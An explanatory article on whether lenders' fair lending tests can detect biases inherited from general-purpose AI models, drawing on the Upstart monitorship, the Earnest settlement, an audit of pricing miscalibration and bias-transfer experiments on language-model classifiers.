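# Can lenders' fairness tests catch flaws inherited from general-purpose AI models?

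## How lenders test for discrimination, and how a base model enters a credit decision

Fair lending law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics when they grant or price credit. The two main US statutes are the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages and other housing transactions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which covers all credit. Lenders have relied on statistical scoring for most of the years since, and they test their scoring models to comply with these laws. They compare approval rates and prices across groups and, if they find a gap, may look for another model with a smaller one. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about this work for *The Fair Lending Model* and call the work probably the longest-running case of algorithmic fairness in practice.

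The people who build a traditional credit model choose its inputs for a single task. A base model is a general-purpose AI model that one organisation trains on broad data for others to use. Familiar examples are large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. An adaptation is anything a lender adds to a base model for its own task: a written prompt, further training on the lender's examples (fine-tuning), a small model trained on the base model's outputs, or a cut-off for approval. An inherited flaw is a fault that was in the base model before the lender adapted it. If the supplier sells access only to the model's answers, the lender cannot look inside the model for the flaw.

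Lenders' fairness tests are mostly use-level tests, which judge the finished system by its decisions in actual use. This should help when a lender buys a component from someone else, because the tests can detect a gap in approval rates whatever caused it. How much it helps depends on what the tests measure and where in the lending process the base model is used.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

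Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A loan officer commits it by waiving a missing document for white applicants but not for Black ones, and a lender commits it by using a model that takes race as an input. Older examination procedures from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, list two kinds of proof: overt evidence, such as a stated policy, and comparative evidence of how the lender handled different applicants. In a paired test, the tester generates comparative evidence by submitting two applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, often a name, and comparing the lender's responses.

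Lenders usually guard against disparate treatment by reviewing the model's inputs. Staff remove protected characteristics, then check whether each remaining variable has an intuitive link to creditworthiness and whether it tracks race or sex so closely that it works as a proxy. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions often keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. This review depends on having a list of named variables, and a lender has no such list if it gives a language model the text of a whole application. The model then receives the name, the street, the employer and the wording of a letter of explanation together.

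Disparate impact concerns results. A neutral practice is unlawful under this doctrine if it harms one protected group more than another without sufficient justification, whatever anyone intended. The Supreme Court introduced the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer's education and testing requirements had screened Black workers out of the better jobs. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, set out the three steps of a case:

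1. The plaintiff shows that a policy or practice has a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The defendant justifies the practice. In credit, the traditional standard is that it meets a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), meaning another model or practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

Some courts have moved part of the last burden to the defendant, who must then show that no acceptable alternative was available. The federal position has since shifted: a rule in force since 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements ECOA, though plaintiffs are challenging it in court and, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws. (NCLC, the National Consumer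 Law Center, is a consumer advocacy group that opposes the rule.)

For an inherited flaw, disparate impact is the more natural of the two doctrines. Nobody at the lender need have meant anything by it.

### Measuring a gap

Take an invented lender with 1,000 applicants from a protected group and 1,000 from a comparison group. Its model approves 450 of the first thousand and 600 of the second. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's:

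AIR = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Equal approval rates would give a ratio of 1. Federal employment guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and 0.80 has become a common rule of thumb elsewhere. It is only a rule of thumb in lending, where Black and colleagues found that institutions used different thresholds for deciding when to look further. Lenders also ask whether chance could explain the gap. That is very unlikely here, because with a thousand people in each group, 15 percentage points is nearly seven standard errors. With twenty people in each group, nine approvals against twelve would give the same ratio of 0.75, but chance could easily explain the difference.

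The AIR works only for yes-or-no outcomes. For scores and prices, lenders use the standardized mean difference (SMD), which is the protected group's average minus the comparison group's, divided by the standard deviation. If the protected group averages 650 on a score, the comparison group averages 680, and the standard deviation is 60, the SMD is −0.5. Moving the approval cut-off changes the AIR but not the SMD of the underlying scores.

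A search for an alternative also needs a measure of how well each model predicts default. One common measure is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of defaulters that the model correctly flags against the share of good borrowers that it wrongly flags. The area under it is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Another common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers who fall below that score. If 70% of defaulters and 30% of good borrowers fall below some score, and no other score gives a larger gap, KS is 0.40.

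### Estimating race

To compute any ratio by race, the lender must know the applicants' race, and outside mortgages it generally does not. Black and colleagues report that most lenders estimate it by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that became common after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described it in a white paper. BISG starts from the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and updates it by where the applicant lives:

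P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to three in every 100,000 Black Americans but one in every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is then 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. The lender either assigns each person to the most likely group or divides them among the groups in proportion to the probabilities.

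Labelling errors can change the test result. Suppose a fifth of the people the invented lender labels Black are white, and a tenth of those it labels white are Black. If the mislabelled applicants fare like the rest of their true group, the measured approval rates are 48% for applicants labelled Black and 58.5% for those labelled white. The AIR is then 0.82 instead of the true 0.75, so labelling error alone lifts it above the 0.80 threshold. Errors can also make the disparity look larger than it is. BISG is most likely to miss Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods, and if they are better off than average, the people it does label Black will look worse off than Black applicants really are.

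Lenders often have no data on sex or on other protected characteristics, such as national origin and disability, and no comparable method for them. One engineer told Black and colleagues that testing mostly covered race and sex because firms believed regulators were content with that.

### What the lender has to decide

The invented lender searches for an alternative, by one of several methods that range from dropping one variable at a time to training thousands of candidate models, and finds this one:

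| | Existing model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, comparison group (of 1,000) | 600 | 590 |
| Approved, protected group (of 1,000) | 450 | 496 |
| Total approved | 1,050 | 1,086 |
| AIR | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| AUC | 0.745 | 0.741 |

In their 2024 article, Black and colleagues count two models as equivalent when their performance differs by less than a margin ε, which depends on what the organisation would notice in practice. The alternative here performs worse by 0.004, about half of one percent. Some of the lenders in the later interview study accepted alternatives within 1–2% of the original's performance, so they would accept this one. Others tolerated no loss. One interviewee described modellers who would argue over a change in the sixth decimal place of the AUC, and another complained that the same firms let a model decay by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it.

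Insisting on the third decimal place of the AUC is hard to defend statistically. If the AUC is estimated from 1,050 past loans, a tenth of which defaulted, its standard error is about 0.03, seven times the drop in AUC in question. Comparing both models on the same borrowers reduces the uncertainty, but next year's borrowers will be different people. Relman Colfax, the law firm that led an independent review of the online lender Upstart, recommended accounting for this uncertainty when judging whether an alternative model performs comparably.

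The AUC also doesn't measure profit, and it averages over all applicants. The lender would make 36 more loans with the alternative, and whether they are profitable depends on the size, price and default rate of loans near the cut-off. The lender would also have to check that the alternative, which has a smaller racial gap, does not have a wider gap between men and women. The business side makes the final choice. According to Black and colleagues, an executive may decide that an alternative is not worth its cost and accept the legal risk of the original.

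At no point in this exercise did anyone need to find out why the first model had a gap of 15 points.

### Four routes into a credit decision

A base model can enter lending before the credit decision, by extracting facts from documents. Mortgage underwriters check an applicant's stated income, assets and debts against bank statements, which follow no standard format, and a language model can answer their questions about the file. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that mortgage firms have begun to use such assistants alongside human loan officers. The researchers built their test from questions that users had asked an assistant already in production. Several of the researchers work at Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company that helped fund the research, so they are well placed to know about this use but also have an interest in the market. Of the seven models tested,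 Gemini 3.1 Pro, since superseded, did best, scoring 80.8% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included items. Its mistakes tended to recur across versions of a question that used different documents. It was 10.7 times as likely to get a second version wrong when it had got the first wrong as when it had got the first right.

A base model can also enter a credit decision by supplying features for a conventional score. It turns text or transactions into numbers or categories, for instance by labelling a debit as a repayment on a buy-now-pay-later plan, and an ordinary statistical model combines these with income and credit history. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) describe language models as candidates for such hybrid systems and warn that a language model's bias may carry through into the credit decision. Their evidence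 comes from research literature, not from a count of lenders using these systems.

In an agent workflow, the base model collects the documents, checks them against the rules, asks the applicant for whatever is missing and then passes the file on. Toles and colleagues call the assistants they studied "agents", but they tested a narrower task, a single question about a single file.

Finally, a lender could have the base model approve or refuse applications directly. Researchers often test this arrangement because it is easy to set up, but lenders don't normally work this way. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models are not standard as standalone credit-risk models and typically predict less well than established methods on tabular data such as income and payment history. The comparisons they cite date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

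How the base model enters a credit decision determines which of the lender's tests cover it. If its output is a feature in a credit score, it goes through the same AIR and AUC calculations as every other feature. Those calculations may not cover an assistant that answers an underwriter's questions. For example, the assistant might wrongly list a deposit as foreign, so the underwriter asks for more paperwork and the applicant gives up. If the lender computes AIR only on completed applications, the calculation leaves that applicant out.

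### Four kinds of inherited flaw

An inherited flaw may be present in every decision. For example, a base model that rates one group's writing slightly lower, whatever the content, would lower the score of everyone in that group. Researchers call it "bias transfer" when such a bias persists after the model is adapted. Use-level tests are most likely to catch this kind of flaw, because they compare average scores between groups and the flaw lowers one group's average.

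A flaw may also appear only for some inputs or some populations. Toles and colleagues inserted a deposit from a named person into a bank statement and asked models which deposits could be of foreign origin. Across the seven models, 15.7% of deposits from people with English names were flagged as foreign, compared with 74.0% for non-English names and 92.4% for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. The flaw affects only applicants with such a deposit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants in a group have one, 30 of those 50 would otherwise get a loan, and the flaw causes half of the 30 to be denied. The group's approvals fall from 600 to 585, and against a comparison group with 600 approvals the AIR is 0.975. No lender would investigate that figure, even though half of the creditworthy applicants with such a deposit were denied. Few lenders test by national origin anyway. If more such applicants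 arrive after the test, the harm grows while the test result on file stays the same. This kind of difference between the population a lender tests a model on and the population it uses the model on is called a distribution shift.

Some flaws in a model do not appear in its answers. Between input and output, a neural network computes long lists of numbers, called internal representations, which may encode facts that the answers do not show. Tripathy and Buckmann gave language models matched mortgage applications with names typical of Black or white Americans. Approval rates were equal, but the difference between the internal representations of the two sets of applications grew through most of the network, and the researchers could reverse decisions by artificially amplifying it. This difference was arguably not a flaw at the time of the test if no applicant was treated worse. It becomes one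 if a later change to the prompt or further fine-tuning lets it affect decisions, and the researchers found that both could.

The remaining kind of flaw is shared by all the firms that use the model. An applicant whom one lender misjudges can normally try another, but if the second lender relies on the same base model, it may make the same mistake about the same person. Each lender's AIR would be the same if the errors had fallen on different people, because the harm comes from the overlap between lenders' errors, which no single lender's records show.

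A fault can belong to several of these kinds. The misreading of foreign names, for example, affects only some files, and all seven models, each from a different developer, showed it to some degree.

### Detection, attribution and repair

"Does the test work?" covers three questions, and a test can succeed on one and fail on the others.

Detection is the question whether the test reveals that something is wrong. The invented lender's AIR of 0.75 does. The 0.975 does not.

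Attribution means working out whether the fault came from the base model. An AIR of 0.75 might reflect real differences in income and debt, past lending decisions in the training data, the position of the cut-off, or a feature that the base model supplied. To isolate the base model's effect, the lender scores the same 2,000 applications again without the base model's features, or with a rival supplier's model in its place, and keeps everything else fixed. If the ratio rises to 0.81, the original base model was contributing to the gap in this system. If the ratio doesn't change when the lender swaps in a rival model, the original may still be at fault, because the rival may have the same flaw, as it would in the case of the foreign names.

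A lender can reduce the harm without knowing what caused it. The alternative with an AIR of 0.84 helps 46 more applicants, for example. None of the three legal steps involves tracing the cause, and the lender is responsible for the result either way. But a lender may be certain that the base model is at fault and still be unable to retrain it, because only the supplier can. Fair lending law, as Black and colleagues describe it, applies to institutions that furnish credit but not to vendors of credit scores, so the supplier may have no duty to fix the fault. Even within a single firm, the people who build a model may not know what is wrong with it. Many lenders keep demographic data from model builders, and one engineer recalled builders who were ordered to change a model but could not see the analysis behind the order.

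The lender can change only how it adapts the base model. Toles and colleagues tried one such fix on the foreign-deposit problem. Without changing the base models, they had each one rate its confidence in every transaction it listed, from 1 to 5, and discarded everything below 5. For personal names, the average gap between English and non-English fell from 58.3 percentage points to 33.1, and GPT-5.5's gap fell from 42 to zero. For company names, the same fix cut GPT-5.5's gap from 78 points to 2, but widened Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70 to 78 and Kimi K2.6's from 64 to 84. A lender that tested the fix only on personal names would have missed these increases.

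## Three US lenders whose models were examined: Upstart, Earnest and an unnamed online platform

Lenders normally test their models in private, but in three recent American cases outsiders saw the data or internal records. A law firm monitored the online platform Upstart for about three years, the Massachusetts Attorney General investigated the student lender Earnest, and a group of academics audited an online platform they do not name. None of these companies used a base model for the decisions at issue. Each had built its own credit model and could change it, which made outcome testing easier than it would have been with a base model.

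### The complaint against Upstart

Upstart has run its platform since 2014. It is a supplier to partner banks, scoring and pricing applicants on their behalf. Upstart (2020) told the CFPB that all the partners share one underwriting model, which learns from every loan made through the platform.

Upstart's model used information that ordinary credit scores leave out, including where an applicant had studied. *Educational Redlining*, published in February 2020 by the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), an advocacy group, concluded that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants because of their choice of school. Upstart disputed this. Five senators wrote to the company, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, joined SBPC in pursuing the complaint. On 1 December 2020 the two groups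 and Upstart signed an agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), that appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor to choose and run tests of the model's lending outcomes. Relman Colfax published four reports, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, in April 2021, November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

Before the testing began, Upstart changed its model to group schools by their graduates' earnings instead of their students' average scores on the SAT and ACT, the American college entrance tests. It also adjusted the earnings for the 400 or so schools where a single minority group made up at least 80% of students. If graduates of one of these schools earn 10% more than the average for such schools, the model treats the school as 10% above the average for all schools.

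Relman Colfax tested only the changed model and did not know whether the old one would have produced different results. The complaint had been about a particular component. Testing both versions would have shown what that component did, but nobody published such a comparison.

### What the monitor found

Upstart uses a machine-learning model to predict how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early, and a pricing engine converts the predictions into an annual interest rate. The applicant gets an offer unless that rate is above every partner bank's maximum. If a bank's maximum is low, the bank turns away more of the applicants the model rates as risky and any disparity appears in approvals, whereas if the maximum is high, more of them get expensive loans and the disparity appears in prices.

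For its main test, the firm took applicants from the first quarter of 2021, gave them all the same loan amount and term, and applied the limits of one large partner bank. The AIR was below 1 for Black applicants and for women, but only for Black applicants was it below 0.90, the level at which the firm would look for an alternative. The public reports do not give the exact figure. The firm chose 0.90 over the more familiar 0.80 partly because a lender can alter an automated model and predict the effect, which is much harder with an employer's hiring procedure. The gap for Black applicants remained in the first quarter of 2022.

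Prices were also somewhat worse for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but the standardized mean differences were below the firm's threshold of 0.30. If interest rates had a standard deviation of six percentage points, a noticeable average difference of 1.7 points would pass. The joint announcement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) reported no "significant" price disparities. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) omitted that qualifier and reported that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

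Relman Colfax attributed the approval gap to Upstart's model rather than to the banks' criteria. It had excluded applicants who failed every bank's minimum requirements, so those requirements could not explain the gap. The gap appeared with and without the adjustments Upstart makes to the model's output, and in data from the third quarter of 2021 it also appeared in the raw risk scores.

It did not say which variables were responsible. Upstart called the gap an industry-wide problem resulting from "decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to the National Mortgage News article *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The model's inputs included credit scores from other companies, so Upstart was partly blaming an inherited flaw. Retraining the model without those scores and measuring the gap again would test this explanation,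 but the public reports include no such result.

The firm did examine individual variables for another purpose, to see whether any acted as a proxy for a protected characteristic. It trained simple models to guess an applicant's group from Upstart's inputs. No single input meaningfully predicted race, but some inputs, including the year of an applicant's last degree, predicted age. The firm scored the guesses using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a group's members that a model identifies with the share of those identifications that are correct. For applicants aged 62 or over, the score rose from 0.06 without Upstart's inputs to 0.56 with them.

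An input that reveals age can also help predict repayment for other reasons. To test whether the suspect inputs did, the firm trained Upstart's model on younger borrowers only and then on older borrowers only, each time with and without those inputs. The inputs still helped predict repayment, so they were not merely stand-ins for age. Upstart nevertheless agreed to limit them further by capping their values, so that the model no longer distinguishes a very long time since graduation from a moderately long one.

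When a column of data was suspect, the firm could trace the problem and Upstart could reduce it. But the firm warned that its method would not detect combinations of inputs that the model forms internally, and a combination may reveal race even if no single input does. Almost everything a base model computes is a combination of this kind.

### How much accuracy to give up

Relman Colfax looked for a fairer model by trying many combinations of Upstart's variables, retuning the model's settings and retraining it. It described two of the resulting models in detail and reported their accuracy on Upstart's own error metric, which covers both default and early repayment. The metric's formula is confidential.

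| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error metric (higher is worse) | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their expected annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both models raised the AIR for Black and Hispanic applicants. Model 4 raised it more, and every group the firm tested had an AIR of at least 0.90 under that model. The firm would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the firm recommended its method for future versions instead.

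Relman Colfax calculated the profit figures as if the existing model's predictions were the truth. This favored the existing model, because an alternative that disagreed with it would look mispriced. The figures also show a conflict of interest. Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would have gained from either alternative, while the banks and investors would have borne the expected loss. Upstart replied that it depends on the banks' and investors' capital and cares a great deal about accuracy.

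Upstart and Relman Colfax never agreed on how to decide whether an alternative model is accurate enough. Upstart compares the old and new models on the same batches of loans, at least 15 of them, and tests whether the average difference could be due to chance. Relman Colfax estimated how far the old model's average error might vary, which came to about 10 points either way, and would accept an alternative whose average was within that range. If a new model did 4 to 6 points worse on all 15 batches, Upstart would reject it because such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance, while Relman Colfax would accept it because the old model might easily have scored 5 points worse on other loans.

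Upstart's comparison is a better way to tell which model is more accurate. Some batches are harder to predict than others, and using the same batches for both models cancels this out. The firm's tolerance also depends on how much testing the lender does, although the lender's business need does not. By the firm's own calculation, using 15 batches would shrink the range from 10 points to about 5, which it thought was probably too narrow. Model 2 would then only just qualify. Upstart itself was willing to replace a model for an average gain of one point, so a loss of 4.8 points is hard to call trivial by its standards.

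But the law requires only that the alternative reasonably serve the same need, and the firm had some evidence that it would. The firm trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative did 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, where it did better on two of five batches. The experiment was imperfect because the firm had used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to drop. Model 2 was also as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default. Its extra error presumably came from predicting early repayment, which matters to investors but is a weaker reason for refusing someone a loan.

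The monitorship ended in March 2024 with Upstart and Relman Colfax still disagreeing over how much accuracy Upstart should give up to narrow the gap. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. It had also developed a new search technique but, because of the cost, planned to use it for disparate impact only when the AIR fell below 0.80. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, because its existing model was built to do well on that measure. Upstart maintained that its approach could still bring substantial improvement, but Relman Colfax did not verify this.

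### Earnest and the school default rate

Earnest mainly makes and refinances student loans. Its first refinancing model was a simple scorecard. Staff chose the variables and their weights, and each variable contributed to a total score. One variable was the cohort default rate, which the US Department of Education calculates for each college to show how often loans associated with it go into default. An applicant who had never missed a payment could lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. Earnest stopped using the variable in this model in September 2017.

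According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the variable caused a disparate impact in approvals and loan terms, with Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be disadvantaged. The document gives no approval rates and does not explain how investigators separated this variable from the rest. With a scorecard, it is easy to subtract the points for the school and see who would then pass, but without the figures, outsiders cannot judge how large the effect was. Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting any of them.

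The office also objected to a rule that Earnest applied until June 2023. The company automatically rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder (permanent resident), before they had completed an application and without considering whether they could repay. The office alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Investigators could find the rule by reading it, without an outcome test. An AIR computed on completed applications would not have detected it.

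The office alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact or checked the effect of individual variables. Under Earnest's policy, its compliance officer should have received written confirmation that each new lending criterion met fair lending rules, but the officer never did. Earnest's explanations to applicants were also unreliable, because it could not always trace a decision to its cause even though the models were its own. When the software could not produce a reason for a refusal, it passed the case to an employee, who had to work out the reason without knowing how the model had reached its decision.

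One allegation against Earnest comes close to the problem of inherited flaws. The company later built a second model, for new student loans, and designed it at least partly to reproduce its past refinancing decisions. A model that learns from past decisions can pick up the effect of a variable it never sees. If applicants from certain colleges used to score badly, the new model may learn to give lower scores for other traits those applicants share. Removing the school default rate from the first model would not fix this.

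In the settlement, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using school default rate and school rank in any current or future model (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The immigration terms are broader, requiring Earnest both to drop the rule and to ensure that none of its models reproduces it. A lender can confirm that it has removed a variable by reading the list of inputs, but it has to examine a model's decisions to check that the model isn't reproducing an old rule.

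Earnest must now test its underwriting models and its automatic refusal rules every year. It must also define events that trigger extra tests, such as a model update, a new model or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and the price for every application, and the repayment history for every loan. It must review its own compliance and report to the Attorney General, with further reports for three years. The settlement sets no threshold for the AIR and does not mention less discriminatory alternatives, so Earnest has considerable freedom to choose its tests.

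The settlement also requires Earnest to keep an inventory of the training data and parameters (the numbers set during training) for each underwriting model, which would be difficult with a base model. The settlement's definition of a model covers any algorithmic tool that Earnest uses for automated underwriting decisions, whoever made it. If Earnest used a commercial language model for these decisions, it would normally have neither the training data nor the parameters to list.

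### The platform that charged some groups too little

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, used a test that, unlike an AIR, accounts for differences in risk between groups. They obtained data on 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large American platform made in 2019, including every variable the platform used to assess risk. Software made all approval and pricing decisions.

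The test is based on an idea of the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices loans correctly for risk, it should earn about the same return on each group. A hypothetical lender might charge two groups 15% on one-year loans of $1,000 because it believes that 5% of each will default and repay nothing. If it is right about the first group, it gets back an average of $1,092.50 per loan, a return of 9.25%. If 7% of the second group default, it gets back an average of $1,069.50, a return of 6.95%. The second group gets the better deal, because its members pay too little for their risk.

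Comparing default rates alone would be misleading. A lender might approve everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of about 2% and most in another have a risk of about 8%, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone. Comparing returns avoids much of this problem because the interest rate is supposed to make up for the risk.

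Pricing on the real platform favoured Black borrowers and men relative to their risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for loans to women.

Coots and colleagues found evidence against two innocent explanations. The first was that the platform wanted lower returns from these groups because their loans were safer. But it aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest. The second was that these borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only good-value offers. The same gaps appeared when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for.

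The likely cause was miscalibration, meaning that predicted default rates did not match actual ones. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same variables, without race or gender. This substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's interest rates were consistent with this. Among people paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

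A lender looking only at overall accuracy could easily miss this. When the researchers added race and gender to their model, its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667, and the margins of error overlapped. AUC measures only ranking, so it can stay almost the same even when the predictions for one group are too low.

Adding race and gender corrected the predictions for every group. But using them to set prices would have been disparate treatment, which is unlawful even when the aim is to make prices more accurate. The uncorrected prices could still count as disparate impact, because courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a reason for price gaps between groups. The lender could look for lawful variables that account for the difference, but nobody knows what they are. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends in a crisis, which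 credit files don't record.

The correction would also have made the platform look worse on the usual test. The researchers estimate that it would have lowered the approval rate of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised that of other racial groups by 1, so the AIR for Black applicants would have fallen. This does not contradict the Upstart findings, because a lender may approve Black applicants less often than white ones and still charge those it does approve less than their risk warrants. But a lender needs to decide which of these comparisons matters before it can say that a model is biased against a group or choose a fix.

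The profit test covers only people who got loans, so a lender that refused creditworthy minority applicants at random and priced the others correctly would pass. The 2019 loans were also still being repaid during the pandemic, when job losses and government relief changed who could repay, so the size of the errors may be unusual. The direction of the errors is less likely to be an accident, since other researchers have found that ordinary credit scores also underestimate the risk of Black borrowers.

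### How far a base model resembles an outside variable

The school default rate is about as simple as an outside component can be. It is one visible number from a known source, and it enters the score the same way each time. The lender can measure its effect by scoring applicants with and without it, and can then delete it. But something similar may remain in other variables. Upstart replaced test scores with graduates' earnings, which are another average over other people from the same college.

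A credit score bought from another company is also a single number, but it combines many facts about a person. The lender can drop the score, but cannot remove only the part that is wrong for one group. If the unnamed platform relied on such scores, they may have caused some of its miscalibration, but the audit did not examine this.

If a base model supplies one feature in a conventional score, it resembles the bought-in credit score, and the lender can remove the feature and see what changes. The comparison becomes weaker as the lender relies on the base model for more of the assessment. A language model that reads an applicant's bank statements may affect a dozen figures in the file, and removing it means paying people to read the statements. Unlike a school's default rate, which is the same number however the lender uses it, a language model may also treat the same applicant differently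 after a small change to its prompt, so the lender may have to repeat the removal test after each change.

An Upstart partner bank is in a position closer to that of a lender using a general-purpose model. The bank can calculate approval rates for its own applicants, raise or lower its maximum interest rate, change its eligibility rules or leave the platform. It cannot drop a variable from the shared model or train a Model 2. Relman Colfax could search for one only because Upstart had agreed to cooperate, and Upstart still replaced the model before the search ended. Firms that supply base models also update them on their own schedules, and most of their customers have nothing to do with lending.

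A bank that uses Upstart's model has one advantage over a lender that uses a base model, because Upstart's model predicts repayment and the bank eventually learns whether each borrower repaid. Coots and colleagues used repayment records to find errors in a risk score they never saw. When a language model misreads a document and the applicant gives up, there is no loan, so no repayment record can reveal the mistake.

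## Experiments on whether a base model's bias survives adaptation

Earnest built a model partly to reproduce its own past decisions, so a bias in those decisions could pass into the new model. A lender that adapts a base model could similarly inherit bias from another company's training, which used data the lender has never seen. The bias transfer hypothesis is that the social biases a model acquires in pretraining, its first, broad stage of training, survive adaptation and cause harm in the new task. If this were generally true, a supplier could repair a model once for all its customers, and a lender could judge a model before buying it. If it were generally false, the lender would need to worry only about its own data. Researchers have tested the hypothesis since 2020, mostly on hate speech, biographies and photographs.

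### Experiments on classifiers, 2020 to 2024

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a bias correction survives further fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa, an early language model that developers fine-tune into classifiers. Hate-speech classifiers built this way tend to flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". The researchers trained RoBERTa on posts from a white supremacist forum and penalised it for relying on words that name a group. They then replaced the final layer, which makes the decision, and fine-tuned the whole model on posts from the social network Gab without further correction.

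The researchers measured bias on 77,000 test sentences by adding up the gaps between each group term's false-alarm rate and the overall rate. A model fine-tuned only on Gab scored 20.0, and one corrected for bias beforehand scored 12.2. But a model first trained on the forum posts without correction scored 14.0, so most of the improvement came from the extra training. Correcting the model during the Gab fine-tuning lowered the score to 4.2. Swapping the two datasets gave a similar ordering. On a different task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the model corrected beforehand was more biased than one that had skipped the first stage.

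Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the hypothesis and tested it more directly by altering RoBERTa's bias before fine-tuning. They added random noise to the model, applied a debiasing method, or skipped pretraining and started from random numbers. They then fine-tuned the model either to guess a person's occupation from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed, or to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages.

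In the occupation task, these changes made very little difference. After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon's biography as a female surgeon's. The gaps across occupations in a model without pretraining correlated at 0.93 with those in the ordinary model. A regression linked the gaps mainly to the fine-tuning data. A 10% rise in the share of women's biographies within an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates, compared with a 0.5% change for a large change in the base model's bias.

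Before any of these alterations, bias in the base model correlated with bias in the finished classifier, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to stereotypes found in both the web pages used for pretraining and the biographies used for fine-tuning, rather than to inheritance from the base model. A lender could likewise mistake a correlation for inheritance if its past loans and its supplier's training data reflect the same history of discrimination.

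The toxicity task nevertheless produced a clear case of an inherited flaw. The researchers deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, such as "gay", from the fine-tuning data. Afterward, the bias pattern of a classifier without pretraining barely correlated with its original pattern (0.09), while the pretrained classifier's pattern stayed much the same (0.93). The pretrained classifier flagged the single word "gay" as toxic, although no fine-tuning example contained the word.

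Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explained how this can happen using a simple linear model. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. During fine-tuning, each example changes the weights in proportion to

(σ(w·x) − y) x

where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, y the correct answer, and σ a function that turns the score into a probability. If an input is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes. Suppose a model arrives with a weight of −0.8 on names in Arabic script, and none of the lender's past borrowers had such a name. Fine-tuning leaves the −0.8 where it was. An applicant whose chance of repaying the model would otherwise put at 80% gets 64%. A test on the lender's past borrowers won't reveal this, because they had no such names either.

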